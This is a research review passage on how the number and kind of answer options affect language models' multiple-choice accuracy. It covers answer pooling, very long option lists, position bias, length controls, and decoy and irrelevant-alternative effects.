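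Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, compared five options with eleven on problems whose answers can be worked out. They used 300 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 300 short stories from bAbI, each with a question that requires combining three facts. For the arithmetic problems, some wrong options were 5% or 20% away from the right number, and others came from combining the problem's numbers at random. The last option was always "Something else".

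In the version where "Something else" was never correct, GPT-4o's GSM8K score with eleven options was within half a point of its score with five. Llama 3 8B lost 3 points, GPT-3.5 lost 12 and Gemma 7B lost 22. On bAbI, GPT-4o lost 3 points, GPT-3.5 lost 2, Llama 3 8B lost 6 and Gemma 7B lost 26. The fifth model, Llama 3.2 1B, lost only 4 points on GSM8K, but it had scored 11% with five options, well below blind guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

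Song and colleagues report no statistically significant difference on GSM8K for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. But a test with 300 problems can easily miss a loss of 3 to 5 points, so the result is weak evidence that extra options don't hurt Llama 3 8B. The evidence for GPT-4o is more convincing because its measured difference was close to zero.

People also checked the reasoning in each reply. With eleven options instead of five, GPT-3.5's reasoning on GSM8K was correct only 1.7 percentage points less often, but it chose the correct option 12 points less often. The longer list mostly disrupted the last step, in which the model matched its result to an option. By contrast, Gemma 7B's reasoning on bAbI was correct 20 points less often.

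### Do models work out the answer first?

If models solved the question before they considered the options, as Ram and Qian suggest, hiding the options until they finished reasoning would make little difference. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested this on 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Each model answered some questions with the options visible and others as open questions. In a third format, it reasoned about the open question before seeing the options.

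Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they answered without them. The simplest explanation, that models worked out a nearly correct answer and picked the closest option, fit only about 23% of the cases that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them. Giving the open answers credit for lucky guesses didn't close the gap for most models either.

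The third format gives a fairer comparison because the model eventually chooses from the list. For models that could make the final choice without further reasoning, Raman and colleagues subtracted the score each model could get from the options alone. All but one of these models still did better when the options were visible from the start.

Strict grading may explain part of the 30-to-40-point gap, because a program compared the open answers with the key and marked a number wrong if it had extra digits that did not match. Raman and colleagues didn't add options to otherwise identical questions. Their results contradict the idea that models ignore the list while they reason, but don't measure how much a longer list would lower accuracy.

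Seeing the options can also hurt performance. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on what people in a story believe about one another's beliefs, and found that reasoning models improved when the options were removed. With the options present, they often looked for a justification for each one instead of following the story. But Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed.

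The answer-first account therefore fits only some combinations of model and task. It fits GPT-4o on school arithmetic, for example, because the model can calculate the answer and then find it in the list. Strong models can also stay accurate on much longer lists. In one of Lee and Son's tests, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from almost 100% with four options to 99.0% with a hundred.

### Answer pooling

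Adding options usually means writing new distractors, which is slow. In September 2026, Eltahir and colleagues proposed answer pooling, which lengthens the list by combining existing options from several questions. For example, if a test has five questions about the same story, each with four options, the model gets all five questions and one shuffled list of 20 options. It has to match each question to its answer without using any option twice.

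A blind guesser would get all five questions right about once in 1,000 attempts in the ordinary format, and about once in 1.9 million with pooling. In general, N questions with a pool of M different options have

$$P(\text{all correct by chance}) = \frac{(M-N)!}{M!}$$

because the guesser has M options for the first question, M − 1 for the second, and so on.

Eltahir and colleagues converted eight benchmarks and tested 18 models on them. The models answered directly, with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Every model lost accuracy on every benchmark. The table shows results for three models on four text benchmarks: QuALITY (long passages), RACE (school reading exams), MMLU-Pro and GPQA (graduate-level science).

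| Accuracy (%), ordinary → pooled | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, 4 → 20 options | 95.5 → 92.3 | 82.7 → 69.0 | 70.4 → 46.7 |
| RACE, 4 → 16 options | 96.3 → 92.9 | 91.6 → 79.5 | 89.5 → 63.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, 10 → 30 options | 89.8 → 88.6 | 56.1 → 44.2 | 42.6 → 25.0 |
| GPQA, 4 → 20 options | 88.7 → 81.2 | 42.4 → 35.4 | 31.6 → 23.4 |

Weaker models generally lost more points, so the gap between the best and worst of the 11 text models on QuALITY grew from 25 points to 46. Some models also changed rank. For example, gpt-oss-120b beat Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points in the ordinary format but trailed it by 2 after pooling.

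Eltahir and colleagues call the lost accuracy the elimination credit. They reason that a model that recognises the right answer will find it in either list, while one that relies on ruling out three weak options will struggle when other plausible answers appear. But the experiment does not show that elimination explains the loss, because under the noisy-score account, a model that never eliminates anything also does worse with 19 wrong options than with three. Fewer lucky guesses also contribute, accounting for about a third of the loss on QuALITY for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B.

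Pooling also makes the task longer and more complicated, which could lower scores by itself. To test this, Eltahir and colleagues kept the questions and pool size the same but replaced every wrong option with the correct answer to a question from another group. On QuALITY, five models averaged 75.8% in the ordinary format, 59.6% with normal pooling and 84.2% with these unrelated options. The models therefore did better with 20 options than with four when the wrong options had little to do with the passage.

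Another risk is that an option written for one question also answers another. Three screening models checked for this, and at least two flagged the same question in 7.5% of cases on QuALITY. Gemini 3.6 Flash got every question right in 52.0% of all groups and in 56.2% of groups without a flagged question, so this ambiguity explains some of its errors but not most.

When groups on QuALITY grew from three questions to six, the pool of options grew from 12 to 24, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy per question fell from 69.5% to 63.9%. The share of groups in which it got every question right fell much more, from 34.8% to 9.0%, partly because each group had more questions to get right.

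A question's own wrong options lower models' accuracy more than those borrowed from other questions. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images and ten options per question, Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options of three questions but kept only three of each question's nine wrong options. Models scored higher with this pool of about 12 options than with the ordinary list of ten. Their scores fell below those on the ordinary format only as the researchers restored the remaining wrong options.

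## What fails in lists of a hundred options or more

Answer pooling produced lists of 12 to 30 options. Two studies from 2026 used much longer lists, of up to 100 options (Lee and Son) and up to 640 (Lin and colleagues). Both teams report large losses and argue that long lists reveal weaknesses that short ones don't. Ordinary competition between options predicts much of the loss, so the results it can't predict are the most informative.

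### One misspelt sentence among a hundred

In Lee and Son's test, a model has to find the one misspelt Korean sentence in a list and reply with its number. Lee and Son used a sentence as a distractor only if three spell checkers found no errors in it. They then made the targets by adding errors to 30 sentences, using only errors that all three checkers flagged.

For every target, they ran 1,000 trials at each of five list lengths (4, 10, 20, 50 and 100). Each trial had newly drawn distractors in a random order, while the 30 errors stayed the same. Easy distractors came from the simpler half of the pool, and mixed distractors from the whole pool, which includes long sentences with constructions that people often misspell.

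All five models date from 2025. A.X-4.0, HyperCLOVA X Think and EXAONE-4.0 are Korean models from SK Telecom, Naver and LG.

| | Easy distractors, accuracy (%), K = 4 → 100 | Mixed distractors, accuracy (%), K = 4 → 100 | Bubble Index, easy | Bubble Index, mixed | Excess early picks, mixed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 → 99.0 | 98.8 → 85.7 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5 → 98.1 | 97.3 → 71.7 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 3 |
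| A.X-4.0 | 97.7 → 95.1 | 89.0 → 56.6 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 1 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think 14B | 98.9 → 80.0 | 92.6 → 21.2 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 53 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 99.8 → 71.4 | 81.2 → 14.0 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 31 |

The Bubble Index is the share of its chance-normalised accuracy that a model loses between four options and a hundred:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{norm}}(100)}{A_{\text{norm}}(4)}$$

With mixed distractors, EXAONE's normalised score fell from 0.749 to 0.131, giving it an index of 0.82. A model that either knew the answer or guessed would have an index of 0. A model can have a high index without using shortcuts such as ruling out weak options, although Lee and Son interpret a high index as a sign that such shortcuts had inflated the four-option score. For example, a chooser that obeys signal detection theory with d′ = 2 would have an index of about 0.6 without using any shortcuts.

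Small error rates compound in this task, because the model has to clear every correct sentence to find the bad one. Suppose it wrongly flags each correct sentence 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they all pass is

$$0.995^{3} \approx 98.5\% \text{ with four options}, \qquad 0.995^{99} \approx 61\% \text{ with a hundred.}$$

A model that looks almost perfect on a short list can therefore fail 40% of the time on a long one, even if it judges each sentence just as well.

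In most measurements, accuracy fell less than this calculation suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97.3% with four mixed options, which is equivalent to flagging 0.9% of correct sentences. At that rate it would score about 41% with a hundred options, but it scored 71.7%, probably because its errors overlap.

EXAONE did worse on long lists than competition from extra distractors can explain. With easy distractors, it was wrong 0.17% of the time at K = 4 and 28.6% of the time at K = 100. The 99 distractors can be split into 33 groups of three. If the scores did not depend on what else was in the list, the misspelt sentence could lose in the long list only by losing to at least one of those groups. Each contest against a group is a four-option question, which EXAONE gets wrong 0.17% of the time, so it should have failed at most 33 × 0.17% = 5.6% of the time, however much its errors overlapped.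 The long list must therefore have changed the scores themselves.

EXAONE seems to have missed errors near the end of these easy lists. It picked one of the last 20 options 9.5% of the time, compared with about 17% for the two Gemini models, which were nearly always right.

Lee and Son measure drift towards early options as the share of a model's answers that fall in the first ten places, minus the share of correct answers there. A model without position bias would score about zero. In the mixed lists of a hundred, HyperCLOVA X Think scored 53 percentage points and EXAONE 31. Roughly 70% of HyperCLOVA's answers and 60% of EXAONE's came from the first 20 places, and about 2% of each model's came from the last 20. The Gemini models' mistakes were spread across the list. A.X-4.0 leaned slightly towards later options.

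With easy distractors, HyperCLOVA's excess was only 9 points and EXAONE's was 2. This fits an older explanation proposed in Megagon Labs' *Order Matters*, that position decides the answer when a model is unsure between its top choices. *Order Matters* found that reordering the options could move GPT-4's accuracy by 13.1 points even where it scored above 90%. But uncertainty may not fully explain the results for the two Korean models. When Lee and Son split the mixed lists into harder and easier ones, both models favoured early options in each group.

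The study has only 30 targets, and running a thousand trials on each does not make up for the small number. Across the targets, the 95% interval for the normalised score with easy distractors at K = 100 is 0.58 to 0.85 for EXAONE and 0.66 to 0.94 for HyperCLOVA, so it is uncertain which model scores higher. The Gemini 3 Pro result is slightly unclear because the paper gives its mixed score at K = 100 as 85.7% in one place and 82.7% in another.

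### Passages and diagnoses

Lin and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families on six tasks, including reranking, sorting scientific papers and medical diagnosis. Each task had 200 examples, with lists of 5 to 160 options. They repeated the HotpotQA passage-selection task with 1,000 examples and extended the diagnosis task, MIMIC, to 320 and 640 options. The last column of the table gives the slope in Khan and colleagues' option-count law, calculated from the accuracies.

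| | K = 5 (%) | K = 160 (%) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-30B | 99.3 | 91.2 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3 | 62.2 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA, Phi-4-mini | 88.0 | 28.7 | 0.79 |
| MIMIC, GPT-5.4 | 98.5 | 77.5 | 0.80 |
| MIMIC, Phi-4-mini | 85.0 | 9.0 | 1.10 |

The falls range from 8 to 76 percentage points, but four of the five slopes lie between 0.68 and 0.80, within the range that Khan and colleagues measured on much shorter lists. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-30B and Llama were about equally resistant to each added option.

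GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, kept declining on longer lists, scoring 68.0% with 320 options and 49.0% with 640. The law predicts similar scores of 66% and 53%, using only the model's results at K = 5 and K = 160. This match is closer than such limited data would normally give, since one of those results, 98.5% on 200 examples, reflects only three errors. Still, the scores show no sign of a sudden breakdown. The small open models did far worse at 640 options. Qwen3-30B got about 9% right, Llama-3.1-8B 2% and Phi-4-mini none.

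Phi-4-mini's slope on MIMIC is the exception. It is above 1, steeper than even Luce's rule predicts, so something besides the extra competition probably hurt the model's performance.

Lin and colleagues also tried four ways of getting the models to reason more: step-by-step reasoning, criticising a first answer, studying worked examples, and comparing the options two at a time. Some raised accuracy, but with all four, accuracy still fell as the list grew.

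### What the shrinking gold margin means

Lin and colleagues computed the log-probability that the model would answer with each option's number. They then tracked the gold margin, which is the right answer's log-probability minus that of the strongest distractor.

The margin shrank steadily as the list grew. On HotpotQA, with each score divided by the number of tokens in the answer, the average margin fell from 1.97 at K = 5 to 0.80 at K = 160 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi-4-mini. Llama's average was negative at K = 160 even though it still answered most questions correctly, because its margins were larger in size, on average, on the questions it got wrong.

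The gold answer's score fell sharply while the distractors' scores stayed fairly stable. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models become less confident in the correct answer, not that the distractors become much stronger, and call this gold-margin collapse.

A falling gold score is weak evidence of lost confidence. The scores are log-probabilities, and the probabilities of all the possible answers cannot add up to more than 1, so added options take probability from the existing ones. Suppose the gold answer has a probability of 0.90 and the strongest distractor 0.05, and new options then take half of the total. The first two probabilities drop to 0.45 and 0.025. The gold score falls by 0.69 nats, but the odds are still 18 to 1, so the margin between the two scores hasn't changed. The shrinking margin is stronger evidence, because spreading the same probability over more options cannot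 produce it.

Longer lists tend to contain a stronger best distractor, which can lower the odds of the correct answer. In one of the models, the correct answer's average probability fell from 0.88 with 5 options to 0.44 with 160, while the strongest distractor's rose from 0.11 to 0.22. The ratio of these averages fell from 8 to 2, a drop of 1.39 nats in its logarithm. If distractor scores are normally distributed, the expected best of 159 is about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the expected best of four. A standard deviation of 0.85 nats would therefore explain the whole drop, even if the model had as much evidence for the correct answer as before.

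This account also explains why the distractors' scores looked stable. Adding options raises the best distractor's score because there are more draws, but lowers it because probability is spread over more options, and the two effects can roughly cancel out.

Lin and colleagues' average margins can't show whether the evidence for the gold answer weakened, because the best rival changes as the list grows. A better test would compare the gold answer with the same rival throughout. When Khan and colleagues did this in Laya, their small decision model, the gap widened in the gold answer's favor as the list grew. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) ran a similar test on Jev, a commercial decision model. Every added option moved the odds between the gold answer and its strongest rival, and the distortion grew each time the list doubled. Scores can therefore depend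 on the rest of the list, but they don't always move against the right answer.

### Why early options win

Lin and colleagues found a bias toward early options that is harder to explain as ordinary competition between options. On MIMIC with 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. An unbiased model would make about 20% of its choices there. The bias grew as the list got longer.

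When Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering, so that the first option in the list had the highest number, the models still favoured the options that came first. This bias therefore did not come from a preference for small numbers.

They then tested whether a correct answer that appears late can displace a distractor the model favoured early on. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a HotpotQA list without the correct answer and noted which distractor scored highest, then inserted the correct answer at different places in a list of 80. The later it appeared, the lower its probability and the more often the model still chose that distractor. Other models showed the same trend on a task about scientific papers, although the probability of the correct answer sometimes rose slightly near the end of the list.

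Lin and colleagues describe this as a failure to revise earlier preferences. But a fixed bias toward options near the top would produce the same pattern, because a correct answer inserted late would benefit less than one inserted early. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model settles on an option partway through the list.

Attention was one possible source of such a bonus. A model's attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to its next computation, and some researchers have traced position effects in long documents to these weights. Lin and colleagues compared the weights with the models' choices on HotpotQA with 80 options. Llama spread its attention fairly evenly across the list, and Phi-4-mini put much more on later options, yet both mostly chose early ones. The overall distribution of attention therefore doesn't explain why these models favour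 early options.

Newer models are less biased, though the evidence comes from shorter lists. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models choose between answers to questions about videos. GPT-5.6 Sol did not reliably favor the first option, but some position bias remained. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) moved the correct tool from first to tenth place in 2,795 lists of ten tools. Accuracy fell from 80% to 67% for GPT-6 Luna Decisions but rose from 78% to 80% for Jev. In Laya, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher when the correct answer came first than when it came last, but only in two of their label pools. Position bias evidently varies a lot between models, and it isn't always small in recent ones.

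### Is the prompt simply too long?

A list of a hundred options also makes the prompt long, and length alone might cause errors. Lee and Son tested this by adding irrelevant material before or after the question: Korean text about astronomy, an English translation of it, rows of symbols, or a meaningless numbered list. With easy distractors, the padding lengthened a four-option prompt from 262 tokens to between 1,900 and 2,900, similar to the 2,400 or so in an unpadded prompt with a hundred options. They report that the accuracy trends stayed largely stable, and conclude that comparing the sentences was the main difficulty.

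The conclusion holds for the Gemini models and A.X-4.0. At K = 100, their accuracy varied by less than 14 points across the eight kinds of padding, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose slightly with some of them. HyperCLOVA X Think was much more sensitive to padding. With easy distractors, English padding lowered its accuracy by 48 points in the worse of the two placements, while the meaningless Korean list lowered it by at most 2. Since the two paddings were similar in length, their language or content must have mattered more than the number of tokens.

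Lin and colleagues' length control gives a less clear result on MIMIC, the medical task. The neutral text lowered accuracy for all three models at all six lengths, by an average of 2.5 points for Qwen3-30B and 6.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's loss reached 8.5 points with 7,520 added tokens, the longest text they tried. A MIMIC prompt with 160 options has about 18,600 tokens, so the control fell well short of the length whose effect it was meant to rule out.

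Even so, length is unlikely to be the main cause, since neutral text never lowered Phi-4-mini's score by more than 5.5 points, while extra options lowered it by 76. Lin and colleagues also gave Llama wordier distractors on the same task, which lengthened the 160-option prompt from about 13,100 to 20,100 tokens. The extra words did not consistently reproduce the losses caused by extra options. Length probably contributes a few points on MIMIC, and possibly more in the longest prompts.

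Research on finding facts in long texts gives similar results. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and asked five small models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96% to 100% correct with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When Liu filled the same space with sentences in the same format about randomly chosen things, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

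Nearly all of that loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code. This makes the test a poor model of multiple choice, because a reader given two codes for the same river could only guess which is right. Sentences that shared only the format did little harm in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. Liu's result is therefore strong evidence that adding neutral text does little harm to retrieval, but weaker evidence about what ordinary distractors do. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) also kept the length fixed, at 300 records and about 20,000 tokens, and found that accuracy still depended on the kind of distractor.

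Liu's work also shows that length controls can easily go wrong. Some researchers hide the filler from the model's attention but still count its positions, which leaves the question far from the evidence. At 32,000 tokens, this lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while the same filler did not lower it when visible. The type of visible filler also matters. On MMLU, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, but the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

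Attention was more informative in this test than in Lin and colleagues' comparison. Liu picked the eight attention heads (separate attention units) that focused most on the evidence in a short prompt, then measured how much attention those heads still gave the evidence in a long one. This measure explained 35–58% of the variation in the loss, whereas prompt length explained 2–8%. Attention in selected heads may track the right answer even when attention over a whole list does not track the model's choice. Liu did not test whether altering the attention changed the answers, so something else could explain the link.

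### Sparser hidden states

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, looked for the effect of extra options inside the model. They examined the last hidden state, the long list of numbers from which a model computes its next token. One of their measures is the share of its total squared size that comes from the largest tenth of the numbers:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{largest } 10\%} h_i^2}{\sum_{i} h_i^2}$$

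A high S means that a few numbers dominate the hidden state, which is then called sparse. Jin and colleagues took the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro and added five or ten more distractors by altering existing options, for example by flipping a sign or changing a unit. In Qwen2.5-3B, the hidden state became sparser at 15 options and again at 20, in nearly all of the 14 subjects and on all four of their measures of sparsity.

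They found the same change with harder mathematics problems, with statements that contradicted what the model had learned, and with contexts that grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Adding options increases both competition and length, so sparsity can't separate their effects. Jin and colleagues attribute the change to unfamiliar input. When they trained a small model from scratch, its hidden states became less sparse as it mastered its data. Twenty-option questions are probably rare in training data, so that explanation is plausible here. But sparsity is only weakly related to the difficulty of individual questions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was about 0.13 across a large set of mathematics problems.

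### Newer models on long lists

Recent tests with more than a hundred options mostly cover decision models and mid-sized open models, not the flagship chat systems. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, October 2026) reports the most controlled test. It used 600 requests from the CLINC150 intent test and offered 5, 20, 50 or all 150 intents, with each longer list containing the shorter ones.

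| Accuracy (%) | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, written probabilities | 99.5 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 94.2 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, scored by option name | 99.5 | 98.2 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, written probabilities | 98.2 | 86.3 | 41.5 | 68.3 |
| Kev-9B, an open decision model | 98.0 | 95.2 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Laya, English version | 93.2 | 85.2 | 2.0 | – |

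The top three rows show a gradual decline, with log-odds slopes of 0.69, 0.62 and 0.82, though a score of 99.5% is based on only three errors. These new models are far more accurate on this task than the older models in Lin and colleagues' study, but extra options reduce their odds of a right answer at about the same rate.

When Rafe and Das had Qwen3.6-27B write out a probability for every option, its accuracy fell to 41.5% with 50 options and then recovered to 68.3% with 150. The longer list contained all the options in the shorter one, so competition among options can't explain the recovery. The problem is more likely in the written replies.

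Laya's collapse has a simpler cause, its limit of 192 tokens for the options. The descriptions of 50 intents needed 302, so the program cut every option down to its bare name. With 150 options, some no longer fitted into the input, and the model rejected the question. Without the descriptions, the English version picked from the first fifth of the list 84% of the time. Someone who saw only its accuracy and choices might have concluded that it had severe position bias. The token limit may also partly explain why Khan and colleagues' law overestimated Laya's accuracy on 35 labels, depending on how long their labels were.

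How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the options. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), accuracy at choosing the right software tool fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. That is far above GPT-5.4's 49.0% on 640 diagnoses, probably because most tools have nothing to do with a given request. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested Jev on five datasets with more than 300 labels, and without task-specific training it scored below both comparison methods on all five.

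*JevCascade* (2026) argues that near-duplicate labels matter more than the number of labels. On CLINC150, a 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 86.4% when choosing from 15 random labels, while a 4-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% on the full list of 150. That comparison alone can't prove the claim, because the random list was both shorter and less likely to contain near-duplicates.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) unintentionally provides a better test. Its models can compare at most 26 options at once, so they split longer lists into groups of up to 25 and send the top three from each group to a final round. A list of 151 options makes seven groups and about 21 finalists. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 95.7% with 26 options and 86.7% with 151, although it never compared more than 25 of the 151 at once. The first round eliminated the correct answer in only 0.2–0.7% of cases. Nearly all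 of the nine-point loss therefore came from the short final list, where the model had to choose between the correct answer and the strongest of the other 150 options.

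## Whether an irrelevant option shifts the choice between the others

Adding an option can change how strongly a model prefers one existing option to another, even when the model gives the new option almost no probability. This cannot happen under Luce's choice rule, which implies that the ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same whatever else is on the list. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

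Suppose a model gives "Solar" 80% and "Natural gas" 20%, which is odds of 4 to 1. A test writer then adds "Coal", which gets 10%. Under independence, the other two share the remaining 90% in the same ratio, so "Solar" gets 72% and "Natural gas" 18%. If the model gave them 76% and 14% instead, the odds would be 5.4 to 1, and adding "Coal" would have shifted the log-odds by 0.3 nats towards "Solar", the right answer.

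### Near-duplicates and decoys

People violate independence, sometimes for good reason. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. Independence requires driving and the red bus to stay equally popular, so if the two colours are equally attractive, each of the three options gets a third. But the new paint gives drivers no reason to switch, so a sensible forecast is 50% for the car and 25% for each colour of bus. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection to Luce's theory in 1960.

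The usual method of training chatbots fits a reward model to people's choices between replies and assumes that adding a reply doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the others. This assumption can make the model score replies wrongly. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, trained a reward model on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When it learned from pairs, it correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher. When it learned from sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it scored GPT-3.5's higher, even if a large majority preferred GPT-4's, because the similar GPT-4 answers split the vote. If 70% of people want a GPT-4 answer, each of the three gets about 23% of the choices, and the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

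The decoy effect breaks an even weaker rule than independence, that adding an option should never make an existing one more popular. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone rated 60. The shop then adds a $400 phone rated 50, which is worse than the $350 phone on both price and quality but still better made than the $130 one. The marketing researchers Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that such a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. Some later attempts to replicate the effect failed, but Huber and colleagues replied in 2014 that it returns when experimenters keep to the original design.

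### Decoys and language models

Early experiments on language models gave mixed results. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, offered models phones, frying pans, cars and houses, with and without a decoy. Their score is the change in the share of trials in which the model chose the target (the option that beats the decoy) when the decoy was added. GPT-4 scored 0.38 when the target was the more expensive product but only 0.05 when it was the cheaper one. The two scores were −0.18 and 0.20 for Flan-T5-XXL, and −0.15 and −0.17 for the original GPT-3.

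GPT-3 almost always chose whichever option came last, so its negative scores don't show a reversed decoy effect. The experiment used every order, which put the target last in half of the two-option lists and a third of the three-option lists. A model that always chose the last option would therefore score 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17. Flan-T5 chose the expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, which left little room for a decoy to increase that share.

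Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters. In one prompt, one nurse has three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and another has six years of clinical decision-making and three of patient care. A third candidate, the decoy, has two and five, so the first nurse, the target, beats the decoy on both counts and the second does not. Averaged over all six orders of the candidates, adding a decoy raised the target's chances in all six jobs for GPT-3.5 and in five of six for GPT-4. A detailed warning about the effect did not reliably reduce it. For GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only if their pronouns matched. Adding a candidate worse than both rivals had little influence.

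These models are now several generations old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bösch, who found that decoys also influence agents that shop through a graphical interface. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, then added a third with a lower return and higher risk than either. They summarise the change D in the log-odds between the original two as

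$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}$$

which is 1 if the odds do not move. The average ran from 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, roughly equivalent to shifts of 0.2 and 2.7 nats. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.50 and GPT-4o 0.30.

The ranking partly reflects how strongly each model's scores respond to differences in a portfolio's value. Llama's scores respond about forty times less than Gemma's, so its odds could shift less. Large shifts also do not imply bad choices. When one portfolio was better on both counts, every model preferred it, and Buchanan and Foster conclude that the instability affects decisions only when two options are nearly tied.

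Removing an option can also shift the choice between the others. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) describes adapting questions from the World Values Survey for Google's models while working there in 2022. Asked how important family is, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". After Johnson removed "not at all important", which had received very little probability, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The odds between the two answers would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1, whereas under independence they would stay the same. "Not very important" may gain because it is now the most negative answer available. Johnson gives these numbers as an illustration, so they don't show how often such changes happen.

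### Measuring the shift in Jev

None of those questions has a right answer, so the experiments can't show whether an irrelevant option makes a model less accurate. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026) tested this with 299,463 calls to the commercial decision model Jev. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis before collecting data. They used banking requests (BANKING77), general requests to an assistant (CLINC150) and, as a control, news topics.

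For each text, they first ran the full list of labels to find the strongest wrong answer. They then compared Jev's probabilities when the list held only the gold answer and that wrong answer with its probabilities when a third option was added. They measured the change in the log-odds between the original two options, averaged over option orders to cancel out any preference for the first position.

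Jev can give different probabilities when it receives exactly the same question twice, so some change would appear even if the third option did nothing. The researchers therefore ran every list twice and calculated

$$y = \Delta L^2 - \frac{n_3^2 + n_2^2}{2}$$

where ΔL is the measured shift, n₃ the difference between the two runs of the three-option list, and n₂ the same for the pair. Squaring the measured shift adds the noise of both lists to the true squared shift. The difference between two identical runs has twice the variance of one run, so halving the squared differences gives exactly the amount to subtract. The square root of the average y is the typical size of the systematic shift, whatever its direction.

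| Third option | Typical shift (nats) | Average shift towards the gold answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Label from an unrelated field | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same test | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Label similar to the gold answer | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Label similar to the strongest wrong answer | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the strongest wrong answer | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

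The ranges cover the two main tests, and the averages come from lists with the third option last. The unrelated label received at most 0.1% of the probability, but it still shifted the odds between the other options by more than the noise in the same comparisons, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. The shift was statistically significant for all ten combinations of option and test.

For most kinds of option, the typical shift is much larger than the average shift, because the added option moved the odds towards the gold answer on some texts and away from it on others. Only options that resembled the wrong answer shifted the odds in a clear direction. They took probability from the answer they resembled, as in the red bus/blue bus problem, which is the opposite of a decoy's effect. Labels similar to the gold answer did not detectably lower its odds. The shifts for similar options and paraphrases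 were larger when the new option came first, reaching +0.57 nats for the paraphrase.

The shift was at least as large on 200 texts where the researchers renamed the options "Option 37" and the like and moved the real labels into the descriptions, so the effect is not just a reaction to the label names. But they measured shifts only on texts where Jev gave both the gold answer and its rival at least 5% of the probability, which was about a quarter of all texts. Shifts could be smaller or larger on texts where Jev puts nearly all the probability on one option.

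### The paraphrase test

Two theories of choice predict different effects from adding the paraphrase. Under Luce's rule, a copy of the wrong answer gets as much probability as the original, and some of it comes from the gold answer. Under the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, people narrow the options down by one feature after another. A copy has the same features as the original, so the two split the original's probability and the gold answer loses none. The table shows both predictions, calculated from Jev's average probabilities before the researchers added the paraphrase.

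| Probability (%) | Gold answer | Wrong answer | Its paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6 | 34.4 | – |
| Luce's prediction | 48.8 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
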